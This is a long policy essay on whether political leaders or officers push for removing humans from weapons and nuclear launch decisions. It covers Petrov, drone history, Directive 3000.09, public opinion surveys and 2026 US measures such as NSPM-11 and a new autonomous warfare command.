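Stanislav Petrov had more freedom to doubt his instruments than Perimeter's officers would have had. On 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the Soviet satellite-warning centre outside Moscow when the computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

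Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm, as Hoffman and other journalists reported. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radars had detected nothing. As an engineer, he also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. So he checked the alarm against outside evidence and his own idea of what a war would look like. Five years later, the crew of the Vincennes did almost the opposite when they read an airliner's movements as the attack they were expecting.

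Popular accounts overstate Petrov's role when they say he alone prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch missiles himself, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and order a launch. He also admitted he was far from certain that the alarm was false, and thought colleagues with more conventional military training might have passed it on. His case is good evidence that a person can catch an error that a machine has missed. But he had time, a second source of information and unusual knowledge of the system's weaknesses, so it gives little reason to expect that people usually will.

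### Do the promises of human control still stand?

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then in charge of arms control at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists had wondered why they needed to discuss AI at all when they had so many other problems, including delayed weapons programmes. By his account, nobody was pushing hard to automate the American launch decision, so the United States gave up little by making the promise.

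The statement is a political commitment, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called China's agreement a valuable first step but said much work remained.

Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2025 to make it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Those safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the policy to the position of Biden and Xi.

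The section is weaker than it may sound. It states a policy but sets no penalty or reporting duty. It also focuses on the final step, when people carry out the president's order, and it describes AI as an opportunity to make early-warning networks more secure. If an AI system gave a false warning, the president could order a strike and officers could turn their keys by hand without breaking this rule.

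The Biden administration had a broader rule. The framework accompanying its October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, told agencies not to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions that execute the president's nuclear decisions or are critical to informing them. In June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, a memorandum mainly about adopting AI faster. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes that framework.

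NSPM-11 never mentions nuclear weapons, and the rule that covered the information reaching the president has probably lapsed, at least in public. A similar rule may exist in secret, because the White House ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues within 90 days. The 2025 act remains in force, since a president cannot repeal a law by memorandum and NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow applicable law. The statement with Xi also still stands, because the memorandum doesn't withdraw from it.

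Congress may pass a firmer law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, and the committee's Republican majority accepted this text from a bill by two Democrats. The draft omits a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Congress was still negotiating the final act in late November 2026, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026).

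Legislators have been trying to forbid automation in nuclear command, contrary to the prediction that political leaders would push for it. There is no sign that the officers in charge of the weapons object to the principle of forbidding it.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

US Strategic Command now runs American nuclear forces. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, told a conference in 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising its nuclear command systems and integrating AI while it renewed its missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in 2024 that he wanted AI to help people take in information and make decisions faster, and he insisted that a human must always make the decision.

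Such assurances are easy to give while the work is at an early stage. Scharre and Depp said in the War on the Rocks interview that at the Pentagon, nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. One use already under way was protecting nuclear command networks against cyberattack.

Early warning is a harder case. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, check and present the data. An AI system that could tell sunlight on clouds from a missile's exhaust would have spared Petrov his false alarm. But if software has already combined the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence assessment, the officer on duty may no longer have a separate source to check it against. Officers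 could then be less able to catch a mistake, even if Strategic Command keeps its promise that a person decides.

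## Why would political leaders want fewer humans in weapons decisions, and have they pushed for it?

Political leaders have the most to fear from a machine's mistake when the weapons are nuclear. With other weapons, a mistake would do less harm, and leaders have several reasons to want fewer people involved. They may hope to lose fewer soldiers, pay fewer of them, act faster than a rival, overrule a military service that wants to keep its traditions, or depend less on officers who could delay or disobey orders.

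Governments can act on some of these reasons without an autonomous weapon. A government can protect a pilot by moving him from a cockpit to a trailer in Nevada, where he still decides what to hit. It has to take the decision away from him only if it wants to act faster than he can or doubts that he will obey. Much of the history that seems to support the prediction of political pressure is about removing people from vehicles rather than from decisions.

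### What political leaders could gain

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson asked his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, whether light aircraft could find the enemy in Vietnam and call in bombers. *Airland Unmanned Battle*, an episode of a Hoover Institution podcast by the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, treats this as an early search for a way to fight with fewer American deaths. Elected leaders have often assumed that voters turn against a war as casualties rise. Schneider doubts it is that simple, and said at a book launch reported by the Hoover Institution that Americans are averse to casualties if they expect to lose or don't believe in the cause. Leaders who assume casualties alone turn voters against a war will still buy weapons for that reason, though a remote-controlled drone protects its pilot as well as an autonomous one would.

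The desire to save money on personnel is a reason to go beyond remote control to autonomy. A remote-controlled aircraft keeps its pilot out of danger but still needs a paid crew on the ground for every hour it flies. Large savings are possible only if one person supervises many aircraft, which then have to make more of the decisions. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, list lower staffing among the advantages that supporters claim for autonomous weapons, along with speed and less dependence on communication links.

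Speed is the most direct reason to remove a person from a decision, since a weapon that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. But this motive isn't specific to political leaders. For example, sailors accepted the automatic Phalanx gun without ministers having to force it on them.

### Officers as agents

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who described the always/never dilemma, set out a general model of how civilians control officers in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). He borrowed it from economics, where a principal hires an agent to do a job. The agent usually knows more about the job than the principal and may want something different.

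In Feaver's version, civilians are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it done, and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences. A general can put in 16 hours a day and still be shirking. Civilians decide how closely to watch officers, which takes time and uses up goodwill. Officers decide whether to comply partly by guessing how likely civilians are to catch and punish them.

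Suppose a defence minister orders an air force to keep 40 drones over a war zone. The air force says it has enough pilots for 20 and needs two years to train the rest. This may be true, or the generals may be protecting their fighter squadrons, and the minister doesn't know enough about pilot training to tell. She can send in auditors, give the job to the army or sack the air force's chief. She can also buy drones that need no pilots, so that the air force could no longer cite a pilot shortage.

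This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect political leaders to favour automation. A machine has no career to protect and does not deliberately delay carrying out orders. But people still have to write its software, maintain it and tell it what to attack, and they are agents too, so automation could make a minister less dependent on officers but more dependent on engineers. If she cannot judge a general's claim about pilots, she will probably find it no easier to judge a contractor's claim about an opaque targeting program.

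### Why autocrats might want it more

An autocrat has more to fear from disobedient soldiers than an elected leader does. His soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, or they may overthrow him. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army units, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership imprisoned him and found other commanders who would obey, but a ruler cannot always count on finding such replacements.

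Michael Horowitz argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2016 that authoritarian rulers may value AI weapons more than democracies do. A force that needs few people lets a ruler rely on a small group whose loyalty he can check or buy, instead of arming large numbers of citizens he distrusts. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, made a similar argument in a 2015 speech. He expected authoritarian governments that saw people as the weak link to move towards complete automation, and gave Soviet military planning as an example.

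The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. The Soviet Union had the motive and the engineers to remove humans from Perimeter, yet by most accounts it kept officers in the bunker. Relying on a small group is also dangerous for an autocrat. If 50 technicians control the weapons that protect him, a plot needs only a few of them, whereas plotters in a large army have to persuade many people. A hacker or a foreign supplier might also be able to turn off the whole force at once.

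### Missiles against bombers

The long-range missile is the best American example of civilians overcoming a service's attachment to its pilots. Bomber officers led the US Air Force after the Second World War, and in 1947 the service cancelled its main ballistic missile project to save money. Trevor Gardner, a civilian assistant to the air force secretary, revived the idea and set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann. The committee recommended an urgent programme in February 1954, and President Eisenhower gave the missile the highest national priority in 1955. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, still preferred bombers.

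The civilians had help from an air force general, Bernard Schriever, whom they put in charge of the programme. He believed in missiles and resembled the "mavericks" in Barry Posen's theory.

Cruise missiles had a similar history in the 1970s. Air force leaders worried that a missile launched from an old bomber would weaken the case for the new B-1. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, backed cruise missiles partly to have something to bargain with in arms talks. In 1977 President Carter cancelled the B-1 and relied on air-launched cruise missiles.

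In both cases, the civilians wanted weapons that could get past Soviet defences, quickly or cheaply, and did not set out to remove people from the decision to attack. Yet the ballistic missile did remove some human judgment as a side effect. People still decided whether to launch, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has left its silo. A president can recall a bomber for hours after take-off, and its crew may notice that something is wrong.

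### The electronic barrier in Vietnam

McNamara's sensor barrier came closer to automating the search for targets. Scientists advising the Pentagon proposed it in 1966 to stop North Vietnamese troops and supplies from reaching the south, and McNamara hoped it would let him limit the bombing of North Vietnam. According to the Hoover Institution podcast, the barrier combined mines, fences and barbed wire with uncrewed sensors and human patrols. Senior officers were doubtful, partly because a fixed line would tie down troops.

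The part of the system that watched the supply trails through Laos lasted longest. Aircraft dropped sound and vibration sensors and relayed their signals to a computer centre in Thailand. Analysts there looked for moving trucks and passed on locations to bomb. On some missions the pilot flew to a set position and a computer released the bombs. People still chose the targets, though they often knew nothing about them beyond what the sensors had detected. Schneider and Macdonald say the barrier had tactical successes but did not change the outcome of the war. They also credit it with one of the first displays that automatically combined information in real time.

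The boldest public call for automation came from an officer, General William Westmoreland, so McNamara's case was not simply one of a civilian pressing technology on reluctant officers. Westmoreland had commanded American forces in Vietnam and then became the army's chief of staff. In a speech in October 1969, he predicted a battlefield on which computers and automated fire control would find and hit the enemy almost instantly. He was confident that Americans would welcome developments to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

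Westmoreland's reasons differed somewhat from Johnson's. According to Schneider and Macdonald, generals of his generation valued technology mainly because it let them kill the enemy faster than the enemy killed Americans, and only secondarily because it protected their own troops. An officer who thinks this way has reason to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it even if no politician pushes him to.

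### Congress's goal for 2010

In October 2000 Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 2001, which set a goal that a third of "operational deep strike" aircraft (those that attack far behind enemy lines) be uncrewed by 2010. It set the same goal for ground combat vehicles by 2015. The main sponsor was John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who thought the public would no longer accept as many casualties as in earlier wars.

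The law refers to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". Warner wanted the pilot out of the aircraft, but under that wording somebody would still control it from elsewhere. The law is often quoted more broadly, as a sign that politicians want robots to fight.

The armed forces missed both goals by a wide margin. The Pentagon closed its joint air force and navy programme for an uncrewed strike aircraft in 2006. By 2010 the United States had many armed drones, but they were slow and easy to shoot down, so they were of little use for deep strikes against a country with good air defences. Congress set no penalty for missing the goal and did not provide enough money or pressure to meet it. Setting a target in law was a weak push compared with what Defense Secretary Robert Gates did a few years later.

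### Gates and the Predator

In April 2008 Gates told officers at the Air War College that he had been trying for months to get more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan. He said it had been "like pulling teeth" because people were "stuck in old ways of doing business" (excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Gates' "Maxwell Speech"*, 2008). The Pentagon had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001, and had doubled its surveillance in the war zones in recent months, but he thought this was not enough. He also recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the air force had refused to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft.

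In the transcript, Gates criticised "our services" in general, as Air & Space Forces Magazine also noted. News reports, however, presented the speech as an attack on the air force.

Gates's next steps closely followed the principal–agent model. *Gates Addresses ISR UAV Difficulties* (2008) reported that he set up a task force with short deadlines under Bradley Berkson, the Pentagon's director of program analysis. This gave him a source of information outside the air force. He also questioned the air force's claim about how many pilots it needed. The air force used certified pilots to fly the Predator, while the army did not require them for its similar Warrior drone.

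Jack Shanahan, an air force general at the time, describes the pressure in *War Against Terror*, a Hoover Institution podcast episode. The air force eventually kept about 65 drone patrols in the air at once. Shanahan says some of the early reluctance was reasonable because the technology wasn't ready, and that the air force came to accept the mission as long as it didn't threaten its fighter pilots.

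In June 2008 Gates removed the air force's chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, and replaced him with General Norton Schwartz, who strongly supported drones. Schneider and Macdonald present this as part of the dispute over Predator drones. The official reason was the air force's poor handling of nuclear weapons, so the dismissal is only partial evidence that Moseley lost his job for resisting drones.

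Gates pushed a reluctant service to adopt uncrewed aircraft, and he largely succeeded. But he was not trying to remove people from the decision to fire. A crew on the ground flew each Predator and fired its missiles. The drone stayed overhead for hours and sent back live video, so ground commanders and senior leaders could also watch the target, and more people could take part in a strike than when a fighter pilot carried it out with a few minutes of fuel left.

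Gates said he was acting for the soldiers on the ground, who wanted more aerial surveillance. The resistance came from the Air Force, whose leaders had made their careers as pilots. So the dispute also doesn't divide politicians from front-line users as clearly as the rival predictions suggest.

### How the American arsenal came about

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Schneider and Macdonald ask why the United States ended up with an uncrewed arsenal dominated by large remote-controlled aircraft. They explain it mainly by two beliefs, and reject the idea that the armed forces simply bought whatever worked best.

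Officers who had been young in Vietnam believed that the American public would not tolerate casualties, and they wrote this belief into doctrine when they reached senior posts. It led them to favour machines that moved Americans away from danger while keeping control and precision, even if the machines were expensive and had little automation.

The other belief is that war changes in sudden technological revolutions and that whoever moves first wins. Its best-known advocate was Andrew Marshall, who for four decades ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment. His followers wanted networks of sensors and long-range missiles that would cut the time between finding a target and hitting it. This belief leads much more directly towards autonomous weapons than the first.

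In their account, events outside the Pentagon determined which belief had more influence at a given time. The 1991 Gulf War helped the advocates of cruise missiles and precision weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States was chasing small groups in remote places, and a slow aircraft that could watch a house all day became more valuable than a missile network. James Roche, the civilian secretary of the air force, pushed through the arming of the Predator despite resistance from parts of the service. Roche believed in military revolutions, yet he helped build the kind of arsenal that the casualty-averse officers wanted.

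Each service's identity also shaped what it bought. The air force adopted drones more readily than the other services, but in ways that fitted its idea of air power. The army's Future Combat Systems programme planned to link ground robots, drones and smart munitions in one network. But the army concentrated on new crewed vehicles, the network needed more bandwidth than was available, and the programme failed.

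Wes Hutto, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for an Air University journal, finds its causal argument ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald credit well-placed individuals who act at the right moment, but those individuals seem to succeed only when a war happens to suit their technology, so it is hard to tell whether the person or the war was responsible. Robert Coventry (2026), reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, objects that it hardly mentions the CIA's part in developing Predator. This is a serious gap because the CIA had no fighter pilots to protect, so comparing it with the air force would have been a good test of how much service identity matters.

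Despite these weaknesses, the book gives good reason to doubt that this was a simple contest between civilians and officers. Officers held one of the two beliefs at least as strongly as politicians did, and several of the civilians who promoted new weapons had served in the military.

Robert Work, who had spent 27 years in the marines, is the clearest example before 2025 of a civilian leader pressing for autonomy itself. As deputy defense secretary he promoted the "third offset", a plan to keep ahead of China and Russia partly through AI and large numbers of uncrewed systems. He expected networks of weapons and sensors to work faster than before, won funding from Congress, and signed the memo that created Project Maven. He mainly wanted to act faster than rivals, which is also the motive most likely to lead to people being removed from decisions. But Work said in 2016 that the United States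 would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber defence. Maven began as software for analysing drone video, and Shanahan, the general who built it up, was enthusiastic.

### Who wrote the restraints of 2012?

Civilian officials also wrote the main American restriction on autonomous weapons, and no rebellion by officers forced them to. Paul Scharre, then a policy official in the defense secretary's office, led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, and Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012.

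The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or things the operators did not mean to hit. The directive listed possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and mistakes by people using the machine. Soldiers express much the same worries in surveys. A few months earlier, the Defense Science Board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". Its advice covered far more than weapons, so the two documents don't strictly conflict, but they show that civilian advisers and officials had different priorities that year.

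The 2012 directive can also be read as permission, because it gave programme managers who wanted to build an autonomous weapon a clear route to approval, which they had lacked. It is still strong evidence that civilians don't always press for automation, but much weaker evidence that they will keep restraining automation, because later officials can change the policy without asking Congress.

### Are voters an obstacle?

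Elected leaders may hesitate to adopt weapons that choose whom to kill if voters dislike them. Rosendorf and colleagues cite an Ipsos survey in several countries in which about 61 percent of people opposed such weapons. But such a poll may partly measure dislike of war, so they designed an experiment that made people choose between two weapons.

In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The commander was deciding whether to strike a suspected training camp with a drone that a human pilot controlled or with one that chose its own target. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups:

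- The control group learned nothing about how often either drone mistook civilians for insurgents.
- The "equal risk" group learned that both drones made this mistake equally often.
- Another group learned the same, and also that officers would answer for any unlawful killing.
- The "unequal risk" group learned that the remote-controlled drone had a modestly higher risk.
- The "highly unequal risk" group learned that the remote-controlled drone had a much higher risk.

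Only 7 percent of the control group preferred the autonomous drone. Telling people that the risks were equal roughly doubled the odds that they would choose it (odds ratio 2.0), and telling them that it was modestly safer multiplied those odds by a further 10.2. Applied to the 7 percent, these ratios imply support of roughly 13 percent and then about 60 percent. Making the autonomous drone much safer produced no clear further gain (odds ratio 1.2, p = 0.31), so a sizeable minority seems to object for reasons other than accidents. Naming accountable officers also made no significant difference.

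A separate sample of 300 people helps explain the low starting point. Given no figures, they guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37 percent. Even those who thought the risks were similar tended to prefer the human pilot.

This suggests that public opposition is broad but could weaken quickly. A government that persuaded people its machines made fewer mistakes might win over many opponents. But persuading them could be harder than the experiment implies, because participants had to accept the error rates as facts. Real voters would hear the figures from a defence ministry or a manufacturer with an interest in the answer, and might also see video of a strike that went wrong.

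A larger survey from early 2026, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots*, covered a wider range of uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system had the lowest average rating in every country, but Britain was the only one where that average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

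| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Britain | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyses satellite images to find supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.14 |

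The bottom two rows are hard to reconcile. People agreed very strongly that a machine should never make a life-and-death decision without human control, but gave a middling rating to a system that does so. The word "defence" probably raised the rating, and Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. Many people also had no firm view. In France, about a third of the sample did not rate the autonomous system.

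Moral objections to lethal autonomy predicted lower support for the autonomous system but were almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. The best predictor was whether a person thought AI was good for society in general, followed by how willing they were to accept military force. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected; they had predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that some people may fear AI and so want their own country to have it before its enemies do, though a single survey can't confirm this.

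So political leaders who want AI to find targets face little public resistance, and those who want it to attack by itself face more. Neither study measured whether people would change their vote over this. Public wariness restrains politicians only if ignoring it hurts them politically, and how drones select targets rarely decides elections.

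## Who is driving the United States towards autonomous weapons now?

During 2026 the Trump administration pressed the armed forces to adopt AI and drones much faster. Most of its measures are about buying equipment, and a force with ten times as many drones can still have a person choose every target. Two other developments concern human control more directly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred an AI company from the Pentagon's supply chain after it refused to let the armed forces use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Joint Staff, the largely military headquarters that works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the most explicit official forecast of AI that acts first while people watch.

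### Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for turning the department into an "AI-first" fighting force. He also ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association.

American law and policy don't forbid autonomous weapons, so a company that accepts this rule can no longer forbid them by contract. The order removed a restraint that a supplier might otherwise have imposed, but it did not require anyone to build such a weapon. The Arms Control Association thinks the order also implied that the department would reconsider its own restraints.

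Much of the "AI-first" effort doesn't involve weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an October order to test AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. The Pentagon has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon can use those networks for targeting as well as paperwork, so the agreements alone don't show how much it wants AI to do.

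President Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI and national security, on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That is a fair description of the memorandum's priorities. In it, he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and gives agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they get the newest models quickly.

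But the White House memorandum does not order the Pentagon to remove people from decisions. It orders new testing methods and a training curriculum, keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties, and requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that nobody could monitor or correct would probably not meet that definition, but having one officer watch 200 drones that choose their own targets might formally meet it. The memorandum therefore allows, but does not require, a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

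The memorandum's rules for suppliers are much stricter. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on, or alter it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

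The Pentagon's 90-day deadline to update Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September, and news coverage up to early December shows no sign of a revised text. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publicity, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Senate hearing that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times. He said that the technology and adversaries had both become more capable, and that the department had learned lessons from the war with Iran. He expects the policy to recognise different levels of risk, such as those of a machine that clears mines and a space-based interceptor that shoots at Chinese hypersonic missiles.

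Michael also expects the policy to change more often than before, and NSPM-11 requires a review every year. Frequent revision is reasonable because new inventions can make a policy outdated within six months, as Republican Senator Mike Rounds observed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But it would also let officials loosen the rules gradually, without a vote in Congress.

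Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update under the Biden administration, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision. He trusts the armed forces to put reliability first when they choose weapons. His view is close to the refusal prediction, and he knows how the Pentagon approves such weapons. He still wants Congress to require by law that humans have a central role in decisions about force.

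The approval rules would be the most revealing part of a new directive. Under the 2023 version, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs can veto most new autonomous weapons. If civilian leaders removed that veto against the Joint Staff's advice, there would be some direct evidence, so far lacking, that political leaders push armed forces to take humans out of decisions. Shortening the paperwork would show only impatience with delay, which many officers share.

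An unnamed Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but that practice could change.

### The $55 billion request

DAWG is a Pentagon group that develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons. Military Times reported that the administration wanted to raise its budget from $225 million to $55 billion, or about 244 times as much.

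Congress has not provided the money. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for a drone initiative, apparently most of that sum, in a $350 billion package. The package has to pass through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House's budget plan would allow at most $60 billion for the whole package, which also has to pay for munitions and missile defence, and the Senate had not adopted a plan by mid-November. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Republicans have only until 3 January to pass the package without Democratic votes.

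MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee's version of the ordinary spending bill would add $3 billion for DAWG. That is a small part of the request, but more than 13 times DAWG's current budget. Until Congress passes new funding, a stopgap law that runs to 11 December generally stops the Pentagon from starting new programmes.

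The legislators who resisted objected to how the money was provided, not to the loss of human control. House appropriators called the split between ordinary spending and reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", and their Senate counterparts wanted steady yearly funding. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon was too slow to buy new technology and to apply the lessons of recent wars to training and doctrine.

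So the request is strong evidence that political leaders want a great many drones quickly. We can't infer much from it about whether people or the drones will choose the targets, because the published totals don't separate remotely controlled drones from ones that attack by themselves.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth has also changed who manages these purchases. At the start of July he ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to Pentagon leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

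Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech to troops at a Marine base. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons and that the United States now needed quantity as well as quality, which is an argument for buying cheaper weapons in larger numbers.

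The planning team, Project Agincourt, set its first deadlines in a memo of 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

- By 4 December, the team was to send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to set up career fields for robotics.
- By 31 December, it is to consult Congress about the command's legal powers.
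- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command is to reach its initial operational capability.

According to the memo, the command's job is to build and sustain uncrewed systems that are cheap and easy to produce in volume. The published parts do not mention who approves an attack. They suggest some impatience with Congress, noting that the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority if legislation doesn't pass. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may require a new law.

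If Stephen Rosen is right about the importance of promotion, the career fields may matter more than the command's name. A command with its own specialists and a four-star post at the top would give ambitious people a reason to favour uncrewed systems. In ten years, some of the pressure for autonomy could come from officers who began their careers there.

The army's plans come closer to autonomy in the use of force. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, a civilian, ordered faster fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028. The National Law Review's summary lists "autonomous fires" among them, along with reconnaissance, resupply boats and machines that breach obstacles. "Fires" is the army's word for attacks with artillery, rockets and similar weapons. The term "autonomous fires" could cover a launcher that drives and reloads itself while a soldier picks every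 target, so it doesn't show whether Telle wants machines to choose targets.

Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone equipment is a clearer case of pressure to buy, though it does not change the rules for using the equipment, as ExecutiveGov notes. It directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and gives lawyers 10 days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This makes it harder to obstruct a purchase out of habit, but it also makes a well-founded objection riskier for the person who makes it. A safety officer with doubts about an automatic gun might approve it because she can't prove within the deadline that her doubts are justified.

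### The Joint Staff's targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained it in June, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

A new chapter on the future describes current systems as "human in the loop". It predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

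The doctrine's chapter about the future is a forecast and gives no commander the authority to let software open fire. Directive 3000.09 still governs which weapons the Pentagon can approve. But officers learn and plan from doctrine, and a planner who wants money for a weapon that acts first can now cite an official text that expects such weapons.

The same document contains warnings against relying on AI too much:

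- Relying on AI exclusively raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply.
- Forces must avoid depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight.
- An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking".
- Whatever tool they use, commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

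These warnings are consistent with the limited trust in autonomous strikes that war-college officers have described to researchers. They also make the doctrine inconsistent, because it expects machines to act first but does not provide the guidelines it describes as necessary.

It is unclear whether Hegseth's appointees pushed the Joint Staff to make these changes. A spokesperson attributed them to a "multi-year process" that drew on exercises and wargames. If so, the work probably started before Hegseth took office in January 2025, although someone could have added the chapter on AI later. The previous update dates from September 2024, under President Biden. The doctrine came two months before NSPM-11, which gives some support to the view that officers reached this position by themselves.

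The doctrine is also an institutional text, so it is a poor guide to what the chairman or any service chief personally thinks. But it does show that the Joint Staff as an organisation was willing to approve the idea, which counts against any simple account of civilians forcing automation on reluctant officers.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". On the same day, the Pentagon announced that it would field new AI tools for managing battles and choosing targets. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, promised a network of AI agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". If that description is accurate, the new tools are decision-support systems.

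### What Congress wants

Senators from both parties have complained that the rules are out of date. Joni Ernst, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee on emerging threats, said at the hearing with Michael that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She was reacting to the DAWG request, and she asked for policy to keep up with the purchases without asking for them to stop. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, told the same hearing that Congress should set the limits rather than private companies.

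Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, objected more directly to removing people. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and therefore makes it easier to go to war. He also wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering for the new directive.

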